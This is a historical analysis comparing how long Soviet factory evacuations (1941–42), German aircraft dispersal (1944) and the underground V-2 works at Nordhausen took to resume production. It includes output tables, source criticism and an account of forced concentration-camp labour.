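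The Committee had told the tank shops on 11 July to prepare for a move to Nizhny Tagil, but then postponed the start indefinitely. Three days after the order to move came, German troops cut the last railway out of Leningrad. By October, Nizhny Tagil had been assigned to Factory 183, and the tank shops were to go to the Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant instead. Their people and machines had to cross Lake Ladoga or leave by air. Shipments slowed when the lake froze and resumed only the next summer, and some of the equipment and workers stayed in the city until the siege ended. Had the tank shops left in July at the diesel shop's pace, most would have been out by early August. That pace may be optimistic because they were larger than the diesel shop, and the army would have lost the tanks they made that month.

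The Kharkov engine works, Factory 75, went to Chelyabinsk too. According to Shmakova, a historian writing for the fortieth anniversary of the Soviet victory, its first train left on 18 September and its last a month later, and workers were assembling the first engines by November. She dates the government's decree to 5 July, but that was the day of the order for the Leningrad diesel shop. The Kharkov order is dated 12 September in Ermolov's documents, which fits her account of the trains much better. Her date would wrongly cut the lag between the German invasion and the order from 82 days to 13.

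Chelyabinsk's apparent immediate recovery was more an expansion than a restart, because the evacuees joined a production line that was already running. The tractor plant had been preparing to make the KV tank since June 1940 and had assembled its first few by the end of that year. According to Ermolov, it made 514 tanks in 1941, 73 of them in the third quarter. Shmakova writes that KV output in the fourth quarter was 5.5 times that of the third, which would be about 400. This is consistent with Ermolov's total, as it leaves about 40 tanks for the first half of the year. Shmakova also reports a 25-fold rise in KV output in the year to June 1942, but the plant had made very few KVs at the start of that period.

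| Factory and destination | Order | First output at the new site | Time to first output | Return to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, Kuibyshev | Early October 1941 | 10 December 1941 | About 10 weeks | Late January 1942 at the earliest |
| 23, Novosibirsk | By 9 July 1941 | Summer 1941 | Weeks | No settled earlier rate |
| 183, Nizhny Tagil | 12 September 1941 | 18 December 1941 | 14 weeks | Probably April or May 1942 |
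| 75, Chelyabinsk | 12 September 1941 | About November 1941 | 7 weeks or more | Not known |
| 174, Chkalov, then Omsk | 11 September 1941 | June 1942 | 9 months | Still far behind plan in December 1942 |

### Monthly output of aircraft and tanks

The national totals reflect the moves of many plants at once and the loss of suppliers. In the table below, figures marked "c." are estimates. The June 1941 aircraft figure is half the summer level, because Kostyrchenko writes that average monthly output doubled after the first half of the year. The July and August figures are Harrison's average for the quarter, and the October figure is his fourth-quarter total minus November and December. The aircraft figures for January to May 1942 assume a steady rise to the 2,000 a month that *Russian Air Force 1942*, on the popular reference site WW2 Weapons, gives for mid-1942. The tank production figures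 are rounded numbers from the same site. The figures for tanks arriving at the front come from Tank Archives and include imports.

| Month | Combat aircraft made | Tanks made | Tanks reaching the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1941 | c. 1,100 | 500 | – |
| July | c. 2,200 | 800 | – |
| August | c. 2,200 | 900 | – |
| September | 2,260 | 600 | – |
| October | c. 1,800 | 500 | – |
| November | 627 | 550 | – |
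| December | 600 | 900 | – |
| January 1942 | c. 830 | 900 | 696 |
| February | c. 1,070 | 900 | 845 |
| March | c. 1,300 | 900 | 527 |
| April | c. 1,530 | 1,500 | 1,922 |
| May | c. 1,770 | – | 2,723 |
| June | 2,000 | – | 2,091 |

Aircraft output peaked in September 1941, then fell 73 percent to its low point in December. In mid-1942 it was still about a tenth below the peak. The total for 1942 was about 21,700, so output in the second half of the year must have averaged around 2,200 a month. That puts recovery in the summer of 1942, about ten months after the peak.

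From October 1941 to June 1942, Soviet factories made roughly 8,800 fewer aircraft than they would have at September's peak rate, a shortfall of nearly four months' production at that rate. Compared with the average rate in the first half of 1941, the shortfall was only about 1,300, and output was back to that rate by March. The larger figure is probably the better guide to what the air force went without, since the factories had already reached the higher rate in September. Evacuation accounts for only part of that shortfall.

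Tank production fell by 44 percent, from 900 in August to 500 in October, and was back at 900 in December. The factories built about 1,050 fewer tanks than they would have at the August rate, or just over one month's output. These figures count light and heavier tanks alike, and half of the tanks that reached the front in January were light T-60s. Arrivals rose sharply only in April. The January targets visible in the December order add up to more than 2,300 tanks, so December's output of 900 was well under half of what the government wanted for January.

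Evacuation disrupted aircraft production more than tank production because more of the aircraft industry moved. The plants that went east had made three-quarters of pre-war aviation output. Kostyrchenko counts only two main suppliers of fighters by the end of 1941, Factories 21 and 292, and one of engines, Factory 19. The T-34 was also in production at Stalingrad and Gorky, where the plants had not moved, and the government could raise tank numbers by building small, simple light tanks.

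### Why the first machines came so quickly

Most of the fast restarts took place at sites that already had much of what a factory needs. The government had decided in September 1939 to build aircraft plants at Kuibyshev, and workers were putting up their steel frames in the spring of 1941. On the evening of the invasion, the aircraft commissariat planned to speed up such construction and to set up eastern branches of western factories that could receive the main plants later. *Factories and shipyards*, a numbered list of Soviet defence plants, records that Moscow's Factory 1 absorbed Factory 122 on reaching Kuibyshev. Nizhny Tagil had its own steelworks and large halls that still had no machinery. Malyshev had been recommending it for tanks since 5 July, by which time the government had already promised the space to two aircraft factories.

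Factory 174, the third Leningrad tank plant, fared much worse. The Committee sent it to a locomotive repair works at Chkalov to make the T-50, a light tank. On 7 March 1942, before the factory had finished unloading, the Committee dropped the T-50 and merged the factory with another at Omsk, which had to be enlarged to build T-34s. Production began in June, nine months after the first order, and reached 110 tanks in December instead of the planned 250. The second move and the change of product both delayed production, and their effects are hard to separate.

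Keeping core staff together also mattered. Only a little more than half of Factory 18's workforce started work in Kuibyshev, but the technical departments and main workshops arrived almost complete. Most of those who did not come were riveters, storekeepers and workers in the preparatory shops, many of them women with families in villages near the old factory. The crew that had installed the factory's giant forging press three years earlier took it apart and put it up again at Kuibyshev in 25 days. They had no large crane, so they hung the blocks, weighing up to 80 tonnes, from a home-made tripod.

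Managers also started work before the buildings were finished. At Kuibyshev the two biggest halls had no roofs, and trains ran into some of the workshops. Teams dragged machine tools across the snow on metal sheets, electricians ran temporary wiring to them, and builders lit fires to thaw the ground before digging foundations. They kept fresh concrete from freezing by passing current from welding transformers through its steel reinforcement. At Chelyabinsk, the director, Isaak Zaltsman, sometimes had machines running before their concrete bases were poured. That saved days, but a machine tool without a proper foundation loses accuracy, so worse parts probably offset some of the gain.

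Simplified designs helped output grow after the restart. Engineers at Factory 183 simplified 770 T-34 parts, dropped 5,641 others, and cut the machining of a hull from 260 standard hours to 80. A welding institute from Ukraine had been evacuated to the same site, and its automatic process cut the labour in a hull by a factor of five. Quality suffered as output rose and more factories joined production, and in September 1942 the tank commissariat held a conference on poor workmanship.

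Moving did not stop costs from falling, although it may have slowed the fall. Tank Archives' *aircraft costs* (2018) reports that the cost of an Il-2 at Factory 18, which had moved, fell 30 percent between June 1941 and the first quarter of 1942. Over the same period, the cost of a LaGG-3 fell 42 percent at Factory 21 and that of a Yak-1 fell 41 percent at Factory 292, neither of which had moved. The comparison is weak because the three plants built different aircraft, but a smaller drop at the plant that moved is what one would expect.

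### What held them back

Only 2,859 of Factory 183's 17,988 prewar workers (16 percent) and 1,456 of its 3,591 engineers and technicians (41 percent) went to Nizhny Tagil. The planners had evidently expected about 15,000 people from Kharkov and the armour works at Mariupol, but got fewer than 6,000. People from half a dozen other factories and labour conscripts from Moscow brought the total to 8,758. Ermolov takes this mixture as a sign of how chaotic the evacuation had become.

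There was not enough housing for the expected number anyway. By the end of February builders had finished housing for 20,000 people, half the target, and most of it was dugouts. Many flooded in the spring, and some workers ran away. According to Mukhin's study of daily life at the evacuated aircraft plants, conditions were extremely hard in the first years and improved noticeably only by 1944.

Evacuation records list 2,721 pieces of equipment leaving Factory 183, but Memorial Pobeda 79 counts only 1,254 arriving from Kharkov. Some of the rest may have gone to other plants or been left out of the second count. Although the 1,254 slightly exceeded the 1,200 to 1,250 machines needed for the planned 20 tanks a day, they included auxiliary equipment, and the factory could still have lacked a type of machine it needed. Officials in Kharkov signed certificates reporting that almost everything had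 been evacuated, and the extent of the factories' losses became clear only later.

A finished factory could still lack components. In December aircraft plants met 38.8 percent of their plan, but engine plants met only 23.6 percent of theirs. Engines were therefore probably the tighter constraint, and assembly must have relied partly on existing stocks. Factory 18 also needed armoured hulls from a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, which moved to the Kuibyshev area too. The train carrying that plant's parts, equipment and materials arrived before its workers did, and the plant did not deliver the first hulls it assembled there until February 1942.

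The same shortages hit plants that never moved. The Stalingrad plant, short of rubber from Yaroslavl, was fitting all its T-34s with special steel wheels by the end of October. The Gorky tank plant lost its supplier of compressed-air cylinders, used for starting engines in an emergency, so it made its own from rejected artillery shells. Until the spring of 1942 most T-34s left the factories without some of their instruments, headlights or fan motors.

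### Stories of restarts within days or weeks

Soviet officials were already understating the disruption during the war. In August 1942 Yakovlev, a deputy commissar, announced that factories had moved and production "had not ceased for a single day" (Evening Post's *Growing Daily* (1942)). This was true of the industry as a whole, because factories that stayed put kept working, but Factory 18 produced no aircraft for 35 days. The claim also omits a fall of almost three-quarters in national output.

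VVS Air War claims that it was "not uncommon" for workers to roll out their first aircraft from a roofless factory two weeks after arriving. That is not credible for a whole factory, though it might be true of one late-arriving crew that assembled an aircraft from a kit. Factory 18 had roofless halls and crates of finished parts, but its first flight still came two months after its first train left.

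The most specific press report came from a correspondent in Kuibyshev at the end of October 1941. Evening Post's *Soviet Industry* (1941) describes a plant that left Kiev within three days of being ordered to move, beat its production plan for August and in September made nearly twice what it had made in Kiev. It also describes a Leningrad factory that was dismantled in August and back "in full swing" three weeks later. The correspondent added that a thousand others had done equally well. The report names none of the plants, so nobody can check its claims. When it appeared, the Kuibyshev aircraft factories were still half-built and Factory 183 had not yet produced a tank in the Urals.

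The individual accounts may still be true. The Kiev plant brought only 600 workers and trained local people to fill the other jobs, and the Leningrad plant combined with a small factory that was already operating. A plant of that size, making something simple in a finished building, could plausibly restart in three weeks. Factory 183, by contrast, had employed more than 21,000 people, and its tanks needed armour, engines and guns from other plants, several of which were also being moved by rail.

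## The dispersal of German aircraft production, 1943–1944

German aircraft makers were far better prepared for bombing than Soviet factories were for invasion. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), the Air Ministry limited most new factory buildings to about 75,000 square feet before the war. A typical plant therefore consisted of several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres, well outside any town. Karl Frydag, who headed the industry's committee for airframes, thought such plants were 20 to 25 percent less efficient than a single large building. The industry had thus accepted lower efficiency in exchange for protection years before it needed any, but the government did not order it to disperse until late February 1944.

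### Three years of warnings

Focke-Wulf, the maker of the FW 190 fighter, acted first. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 persuaded its president, Kurt Tank, to move production out of range of bombers based in Britain. According to *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (Gilbert, 1946), the firm decided to move late in 1941 and chose Marienburg in East Prussia, Posen in Poland, and Sorau and Cottbus, south-east of Berlin. The move protected production for two years at most, until bombers could fly further. American bombers wrecked the Marienburg assembly plant on 9 October 1943, and they reached Posen in February 1944 and Sorau and Cottbus in April.

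In April 1942, after a British attack, the Air Ministry told firms to spread their stocks of materials among neighbouring towns. Later that year it finished a study of how to disperse the entire industry, but shelved it because the High Command disliked such a defensive plan and industrialists objected that scattered plants would be inefficient and costly. Willy Messerschmitt, whose firm designed the Me 109 fighter, believed until 1943 that his main plants at Augsburg and Regensburg were too far from Britain to reach.

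The industrialists were right about the cost, and in 1942 the danger from American bombers was still small. American bombers did not attack targets inside Germany until January 1943, and the Bombing Survey's summary report found that none of their operations before the middle of that year had a significant effect. The delay is harder to defend after 17 August 1943, when they hit Regensburg hard. The decision lag was about six months counting from that raid, compared with 82 days for the Kharkov tank factory. It was about a year and a half counting from the shelved study, and more than three years counting from the first raids on Bremen.

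The government could have used a lull during those six months. Heavy losses in August and October had forced the Americans to stop flying beyond the range of their fighter escorts. They dropped only about 700 tons of bombs on the aircraft industry in November and December combined, compared with more than 5,200 tons in February. Some plants started to disperse after the summer raids, and the Bombing Survey attributes part of the fall in Me 109 deliveries, from 725 in July to 357 in December, to this dispersal. But the government still did not issue the general order.

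The dispersal came after the raids of 20–25 February 1944, when American bombers, escorted all the way, hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants. Karl-Otto Saur, a senior official in Albert Speer's armaments ministry, said that by 1 March bombs had damaged three-quarters of the factories that made airframes or did the main assembly work. Most firms were therefore leaving plants that had already been hit. Moving set them back less than it would have otherwise, because staying meant months of repairs under the threat of another raid.

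### Ball bearings after Schweinfurt

The ball-bearing industry had faced the same crisis four months earlier. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, so the raid of August 1943 must have cut national output by about a third if other plants maintained production. The Americans returned on 14 October. The next morning Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called an emergency meeting in Berlin and demanded to know why nobody had dispersed the industry. Gilbert reports that he calmed down when someone reminded him of his own promise that the air force would protect the country.

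The government appointed a commissioner with unlimited priority over men and materials, and dispersal started at once. The bombers then did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Even so, bearing output may have taken up to a year to recover, as the Bombing Survey reported only that it was back at its pre-raid level by the autumn of 1944. Aircraft makers still got enough bearings from their stocks and from unbombed plants, which had increased their output.

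### Splitting up the plants

Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was in charge of aircraft procurement, had been losing the competition for raw materials to Speer's ministry, which supplied the army. He suggested that the two organisations combine, and the Fighter Staff was formed as a result. It began work on 1 March 1944 with first claim on materials, labour and transport, and had to raise fighter production while dispersing the factories. According to the Bombing Survey, Saur took over as its chief within days, but Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), thinks Milch kept effective control until at least the summer.

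Saur said he planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, an average of 27 sites each. Only about 300 existed when the war ended, or 11 for each original plant. Gilbert gives a similar number, 329, and dates these moves to March and April 1944. If that is right, the industry reached its widest dispersal in about two months, well short of the plan. Those two months cover only the moves, and recovery could have taken much longer. Engine makers, which had already dispersed some of their work, went from about 51 plants to 249 sites between April and August.

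Each firm had to find its own sites, using the 1942 study as a guide. The urgency after February made it fairly easy to get space, and firms moved into textile mills, tram sheds and other available buildings. The new sites were anywhere from a few miles to several hundred miles from the old plants.

Airframe work was well suited to dispersal because it needs few heavy machine tools. Its most important equipment is the jig, a rigid frame that holds the parts of a wing or fuselage in position while workers join them. German jigs were mostly bolted together from standard steel pieces and did not need to be fixed to the floor, so crews could move them to a new building. Firms could make wings, tails and fuselage sections at different sites, then bring them together for final assembly. A plant at Frankenburg, 40 miles from Kassel, made FW 190 wing panels throughout the campaign without being bombed.

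Before a move, firms usually worked extra shifts to build up a buffer stock of parts. A few had spare machines or jigs to set up at the new site before closing the old one. The Air Ministry or the industry committee ordered both German and foreign workers to go with the work. The new sites therefore started with people who knew the job, whereas only 16 percent of the Kharkov tank factory's prewar workforce had reached the Urals. The parent firm normally ran the new sites as its own branches instead of subcontracting the work.

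Several firms also built the same fighters under licence, so one could help another. In May 1944 bombs knocked out the Posen plant, Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies. The committee that coordinated FW 190 production supplied Focke-Wulf with tails from the reserves of two licensees, Arado and Fieseler, while crews re-established Posen's work at dispersed sites.

Most moves still caused a temporary drop in output. Junkers put the cost of its dispersal at about 50 million Reichsmarks. BMW, which moved engine production from Munich to a tunnel in Alsace and back, lost more engines to dispersal than it had to earlier bombing. Engine production was harder to disperse than airframe production because it needed many precision machine tools and elaborate test stands. The machine tools could be moved, though, and William Werner, who headed the engine committee, reported in September 1944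 that bombs had destroyed only about 5 percent of them.

### Why output doubled during the move

Monthly German aircraft production rose by 109 percent between February and July 1944, to 4,007, while American bombers dropped more bombs on the industry than in all of 1943, with a peak of 10,200 tons in April. February was a low month, which exaggerates the increase. Output in July 1944 was 71 percent higher than the 2,337 of July 1943. Tooze gives a steeper rise, from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 by September. The Bombing Survey's figures imply about 1,900 for February, so Tooze's series probably leaves out some types.

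Most German aircraft plants worked a single shift until 1944, and the Bombing Survey thought that before the bombing began the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed. In theory, it could have lost half its plant and made just as many aircraft by adding a second shift in the other half.

Decisions made in 1943 probably mattered most. Even the simplest fighter took six months to make from raw material, so the Fighter Staff's measures could not have their full effect until about August 1944, when total output was already past its peak. The material for the spring's aircraft was on order because of the production programmes of August and October 1943. The Air Ministry had also obtained about 560,000 extra workers during 1943, more than half from the state's labour administration. The raids of late 1943 had mostly hit final assembly, leaving a backlog of parts and unfinished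 aircraft that the Fighter Staff turned into finished ones. The Survey concluded that Saur had achieved the build-up planned in the October 1943 programme, but had started it in March instead of January.

Some of the increase displaced other production. The Fighter Staff shifted effort from the early stages of manufacture to the last ones, which raises output at first but lowers it later, and Saur kept spare parts to a minimum. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that since February his ministry had quietly brought tank-industry capacity into aircraft production, and he thought this explained the rapid recovery. The aircraft totals don't reflect the capacity the tank programme lost.

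The working week rose from 50–60 hours to 72, and from March to September the plants ran seven days a week. Even so, each worker produced no more per day than before the raids. Daily output per worker was about 1.5 pounds of airframe in the summer of 1943 and about 1.4 pounds in July 1944. If people really worked the full 72 hours, output per hour had fallen by between a fifth and a third. Dispersal must account for some of that, along with exhaustion and a less skilled workforce.

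The switch to small fighters explains little of the rise in output after February. The number of aircraft built rose 109 percent between February and July, and their airframe weight rose 98 percent, so the average aircraft became only about 6 percent lighter. Weight slightly understates the increase in work, since small aircraft take more work per pound to build. The switch matters much more over a longer period, because fighters went from 18 percent of airframe weight in December 1942 to 72 percent two years later.

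The Fighter Staff also relied on terror. Saur and Milch toured the factories in a special train and punished managers on the spot. At Regensburg they court-martialled two contractors who had allegedly delayed repairs by demanding reasonable housing for their German workers. Milch wanted to hang prisoners of war in their own factories if they refused to work. Favoured workers, mostly Germans, received extra food, cigarettes and warm clothes.

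By March 1944 the SS was supplying the air force's factories with 36,000 concentration camp prisoners, and it hoped to raise that to 90,000. Tooze cites an estimate that SS camps made 35 percent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg plant by the summer. At least 20,000 people died in one of those camps, Flossenbürg, and its satellites. In June the Fighter Staff heard that the SS hoped to send 13,000 Hungarian Jewish women from Auschwitz in batches of 500, so that smaller firms could use them too. Forced labour thus supported production at small sites as well as large ones. Comparing only output before and after the move leaves out much of the human suffering behind the recovery.

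Company audits also make Saur's story of a sudden revolution unlikely. In *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) found that most of the seven firms they studied kept adding machines and workers during the war, and that since 1937 the industry had used fixed-price contracts, which reward a firm for cutting its costs. They credit most of the growth in productivity to experience on the job and to outsourcing. Firms that already bought parts from suppliers probably found it easier to disperse their own workshops.

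### The 18,492 missing aircraft

Output rose, but the Bombing Survey estimated that Germany made 18,492 fewer aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944 than it would otherwise have made. About 14,350 of these would have been fighters. The factories made about 53,000 aircraft in that period, so the loss was about 26 percent of a planned 71,500.

The Survey's best estimate attributed about half of the loss to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. Dispersal's half would be about 9,250 aircraft, or three months of average output. The Survey added that without dispersal the losses would probably have been as large or larger, which would mean the moves caused no net loss. But it offered no calculation to support this claim, and elsewhere it suggested that dispersal might have reduced aircraft output more than the bombs did.

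The analysts estimated lost production by joining together pieces of successive official production programmes, treating the result as what the factories would have made, and subtracting what they did make. The Survey's headquarters had warned its teams not to measure losses this way. The method had some support, because output closely followed the plans from 1942 until the autumn of 1943. But the targets in those plans were far below what the industry could make, so meeting them does not show that it could have met the much steeper later ones.

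The programmes also differed. The Survey lists the total output that each one planned at six-month intervals. Joining those points with straight lines gives rough estimates of the planned total for the whole period and of the loss. In the table, the October and December programmes start from the August programme's figure for July 1943.

| Baseline | Planned for July 1944 (actual 4,007) | Planned, July 1943 to December 1944 | Loss | Loss as share of plan |
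|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme of August 1943 | 3,850 | c. 60,700 | c. 7,700 | 13% |
| Programme of October 1943 | 5,404 | c. 77,200 | c. 24,200 | 31% |
| Programme of December 1943 | 4,811 | c. 67,100 | c. 14,100 | 21% |
| Bombing Survey's composite | – | c. 71,500 | 18,492 | 26% |

The first two programmes are less than two months apart, but the loss measured against one is three times the loss measured against the other. The factories were slightly ahead of plan in July 1944 when measured against the August programme.

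German officials disagreed about which targets were realistic. Frydag told the Survey that industry could have met the plans if not for the bombing, but his own committee had been responsible for meeting them. According to Tooze, Saur's experts rejected the Air Ministry's draft of the October programme as unachievable when Milch proposed it, then adopted an almost identical one in the summer of 1944, when Saur was in charge. This account is also partisan, because it comes from an Air Ministry report meant to take some of the credit away from Saur. The Survey called the programmes of July, September and December 1944 "fantasy" programmes, but still measured losses up to the end of that year against official plans.

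Budrass and colleagues found that growth was continuous, which suggests using the trend before the raids as a baseline instead. Output averaged 1,115 aircraft a month in the first half of 1942 and 1,985 in the first half of 1943. If it had kept rising by the same number of aircraft every half-year, the factories would have made about 51,400 from July 1943 to December 1944, slightly fewer than the roughly 53,000 they did make. If it had kept rising by the same percentage, they would have made about 65,400, which implies a loss of 12,400, or 19 percent.

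The straight-line trend is too pessimistic because it leaves out the workers and materials that the government had assigned to fighters during 1943. The October programme is probably too optimistic, and more than half of the loss measured against it falls after June 1944, when shortages of fuel and transport were becoming serious. A loss of 8,000 to 14,000 aircraft, or 13 to 21 percent, is easier to defend than the Survey's figure. If half of that was due to dispersal, the moves and the inefficiency that followed reduced production by the equivalent of one to two and a half months of average output.

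German aircraft production fell short of plan in the winter of 1943–44, whichever programme is used for comparison. Germany made 2,015 aircraft in January 1944, at least 930 fewer than each of the four programmes from April to December 1943 had called for. But most of the dispersal happened later, so the shortfall is better evidence of how much production was lost to the raids than of how much was lost to the general dispersal.

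Aircraft counts also don't show any decline in quality. Gallant (2018) argues in *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing* that dispersal worsened the shortage of skilled workers, which led to irregular output and poorer aircraft. The work is a military thesis that draws partly on Daniel Uziel's history of the industry. Göring complained that parts from different sites did not always fit, and that even landing wheels sometimes failed to match. The Survey agreed that quality had slipped but found no conclusive evidence that bad workmanship had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 percent. This may understate the problem, because Saur's neglect of spare parts would have kept some aircraft on the ground without making them slower in the air.

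### What Allied intelligence missed

Allied analysts thought Germany was making 1,870 aircraft a month in the first half of 1944, when it was making 2,811. Almost all the error was in single-engine fighters, which they put at 655 a month when the true figure was 1,581. Their estimate for 1941 had been nearly double the true total, and their estimate for 1943 had been almost exactly right. For 1944 as a whole, they predicted 22,440 aircraft, and the German air force received 39,807.

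Misjudged damage probably contributed more to the error of 1944 than dispersal did. The Bombing Survey considered intelligence on the industry reasonably good until a month or two after the February order, and says analysts lost track of large parts of it only later. They therefore knew where most of the plants were for much of the time when their estimates were worst. Reconnaissance photographs showed wrecked roofs, but the machines underneath often survived. When Survey teams visited airframe plants after the war, they rated more than 60 percent of the wartime estimates of damage to equipment as poor. The analysts also could not see the second shifts or the backlog of parts waiting for assembly.

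Gilbert wondered whether the Allies would have gone ahead with the Normandy landings on schedule if they had known the true figures. But the extra fighters did not give Germany control of the air. Tooze writes that in the first five months of 1944 the German air force lost as many fighter pilots, killed or disabled, as it had at full strength. German generals in France said they had only 80 operational aircraft on the day of the landings.

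The Survey concluded that scattered plants were almost impossible to knock out by direct attack, but the Allies never fully tested this. From June 1944 aircraft plants ranked third at best on the target list, and crews usually bombed them when they could not reach a more important target. The raids were still heavy in July and August, which suggests that the industry had become tougher, but the Allies did not follow them with a continuous campaign or a serious effort to find the small sites.

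### The cost of staying scattered

Frydag estimated that making the same number of aircraft took 20 percent more workers after dispersal, and that most of the extra workers moved parts, inspected them or chased late deliveries. He also said that indirect workers, who do not build the aircraft, rose from a little over 40 percent of the workforce to a little over 50. The two estimates are consistent. At 40 percent, 100 people building aircraft need about 67 others to support them, and at 50 percent they need 100, so the total rises from 167 to 200, or by 20 percent.

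Company returns for October 1944 suggest that the burden was heavier. They list 154,000 direct and 202,000 indirect workers, an indirect share of 57 percent. If the firms counted workers as Frydag did, the total workforce per direct worker had grown by nearly 40 percent. But they may have counted differently, and some of the increase could come from repairs and fuller record-keeping.

Toolmakers were harder to find than labourers. Every new site needed its own jigs, at a time when toolmakers were also replacing the ones that bombs had destroyed. Even before the general order, Focke-Wulf alone had spent an estimated three million hours of work on jigs and other production tools because of the attacks. The government tried to get toolmakers back from the armed forces and failed. The Bombing Survey thought this bottleneck partly explained why output did not rise as planned in the second half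 of 1944.

Managers and inspectors were also in short supply, and every design change now had to reach many more workshops. Milch blamed short production runs for much of the industry's inefficiency. Ernst Heinkel, another aircraft manufacturer, was convinced that Saur had scattered the industry much too far. He may have been right. If 300 sites already needed more supervisors than the industry could find, the planned 729 would have needed many more, so stopping short may have saved output.

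Dispersal's worst weakness was its reliance on transport. Factories that had moved a wing from one building to the next now sent it across the country by train or lorry. The precision of the parts also depended on transport, because firms sent master jigs from site to site to check the working jigs. As attacks on the railways became heavier, the master jigs stopped circulating and final assembly ran short of components. Output per worker fell substantially after July 1944, which the Survey attributed mostly to overloaded transport. Monthly production dropped from 4,007 aircraft that July to 3,179 in January 1945.

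Dispersal protected each workshop but made them all depend on railways, which no one could hide. Within a few months of the dispersal order, managers were pressing for underground space where they could bring the work back together.

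## German engine and rocket production in mines and tunnels

Production of the V-2, a long-range rocket with a one-ton warhead, was already underground when aircraft managers began asking for the same protection. It had moved into tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany in the autumn of 1943, about five months before the general dispersal order. Three makers of aircraft engines, Junkers, BMW and Daimler-Benz, followed in 1944. All four moves used existing tunnels or mines, which spared the builders some of the digging. Even so, the rocket works took about five months to deliver its first rockets and a year to reach its normal rate, and BMW never made engines in any quantity in its tunnel.

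### The rocket works at Nordhausen

The German army developed the V-2 at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast that British bombers attacked on the night of 17 August 1943. *Zwangsarbeit von KZ-Häftlingen in der Rüstungsindustrie* (Brückler, 2017) quotes minutes of Hitler's meetings with Speer from 19 to 22 August. Hitler wanted production to resume in caves and bunkers, and concentration camp prisoners to build the new plant. The first prisoners arrived on 28 August.

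The decision lag was therefore less than a week, compared with six months for the aircraft industry after the Regensburg raid of the same day. It was about two months if counted from June, when British bombers hit the rocket's assembly line at Friedrichshafen without knowing it was there.

The government first planned to put the plant in occupied Poland, then chose the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen where a company had been digging tunnels since 1936 to store oil and petrol. The layout suited a factory. Two main tunnels, each about 5,700 feet long and 35 feet wide, ran roughly parallel through the hill under 140 to 200 feet of rock, with 47 cross tunnels between them. Workers machined parts in the cross tunnels and assembled the rockets in a main tunnel. Railway tracks ran into both main tunnels, so crews could load finished rockets out of sight. By the end of the war the usable floor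 area was about 1.2 million square feet according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, or about a million according to Gilbert. The Mittelwerk, the state company that made the rockets, occupied roughly half of it.

Crews began installing tools in September 1943. The Survey's report dates the start of V-2 production to February 1944, but its table lists 20 rockets in January. The two dates are probably compatible. The table is an estimate by Rickhey, who became the plant's director only in April, and February was when enough floor was ready for regular manufacture. The January rockets were probably a first batch, assembled during the building work from components the army had ordered in the autumn. The first rockets were therefore finished about five months after Hitler's instruction, and regular manufacture began nearly six months after it.

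The plant was ready for full-time production in August 1944, a year after the order. Production of the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, moved into the same tunnels in July. The ministry's figures in the table below come from the records of Speer's armaments ministry, which contain no monthly numbers before September 1944. Rickhey's V-2 figures for 1945 are probably planned rather than actual output.

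| Month | V-2, Mittelwerk (Rickhey) | V-2, all sites (ministry) | V-1, Volkswagen (Rickhey) | V-1, Mittelwerk (Rickhey) | V-1, all sites (ministry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 20 | – | – | 0 | – |
| February | 30 | – | – | 0 | – |
| March | 150 | – | – | 0 | – |
| April | 150 | – | – | 0 | – |
| May | 300 | – | – | 0 | – |
| June | 250 | – | – | 0 | – |
| July | 250 | – | 1,800 | 300 | – |
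| August | 250 | – | 1,800 | 300 | – |
| September | 500 | 601 | 1,800 | 750 | 3,419 |
| October | 650 | 650 | 2,000 | 800 | 3,387 |
| November | 750 | 650 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,895 |
| December | 850 | 618 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 2,600 |
| January 1945 | 750 | 700 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| February | 800 | 616 | 750 | 1,750 | 2,482 |
| March | 700 | 490 | 0 | 2,200 | 2,027 |

The V-2's move to the Mittelwerk is better described as the start of mass production in a new place, since there was no earlier mass-production rate to recover. Peenemünde's pilot line had made about 300 rockets before 1944 and was making 30 a month that winter, a rate the Mittelwerk passed in March.

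The flat summer figures are weak evidence of how working in tunnels affected output. Early in 1944 about 80 percent of the rockets fired burst in the air before reaching their targets, and engineers needed three months to correct the fault. In June Hitler ordered production cut to 156 a month until they had corrected it. Rickhey's table lists 250 a month for June, July and August, so either the plant ignored the order or the estimates are rough.

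The two sources disagree most about the winter. Rickhey's monthly figures climb to 850 in December, while the ministry's stay between 600 and 700 from September to February. The ministry's figures are safer to use because they come from wartime records, whereas Rickhey was recalling his own plant's performance. By the ministry's figures, the Mittelwerk met about 70 percent of its goal of 900 a month. The original plan of July 1943 was for 2,000 a month.

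V-1 production moved more gradually. Volkswagen's works at Fallersleben kept making the V-1 until February 1945, so both plants were producing it for eight months. Rickhey estimated that their combined output never fell below the July 1944 figure of 2,100 while the work moved underground. The ministry's records, however, show a 44 percent drop between October and November, the month when Volkswagen's share fell most. Sheet steel was short at the time, so the move may not have caused the drop. The V-1 was also easy to transfer because each one took only about 800 hours of work, little of which needed precision.

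V-2 production depended on outside suppliers as much as on the tunnels. Planners arranged three sources for each component made outside the hill, any two of which could meet the need. Only the pump and turbine unit had a single source, a plant at Jenbach in Austria, and Allied intelligence never discovered how much depended on it. Although no bombs fell on the Mittelwerk itself, the Survey estimated that bombing indirectly cut V-weapon output by about 20 percent, through shortages of sheet metal and trouble delivering components.

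### The prisoners who built it

The history of the labour force makes it hard to believe the Survey's claim that the tunnels needed "only minor changes" before production could start. More than 10,000 prisoners from the Buchenwald camp were soon at work in and around the Kohnstein. According to Brückler, they slept first in tents outside the tunnels, then on straw on the floor of a tunnel, and only later in Dora, the camp the SS was building for them. They worked twelve-hour shifts at high speed, with too little food and almost no sanitation. Hans Kammler, the head of SS construction, reportedly told his staff not to worry about the deaths, because the work had to go on.

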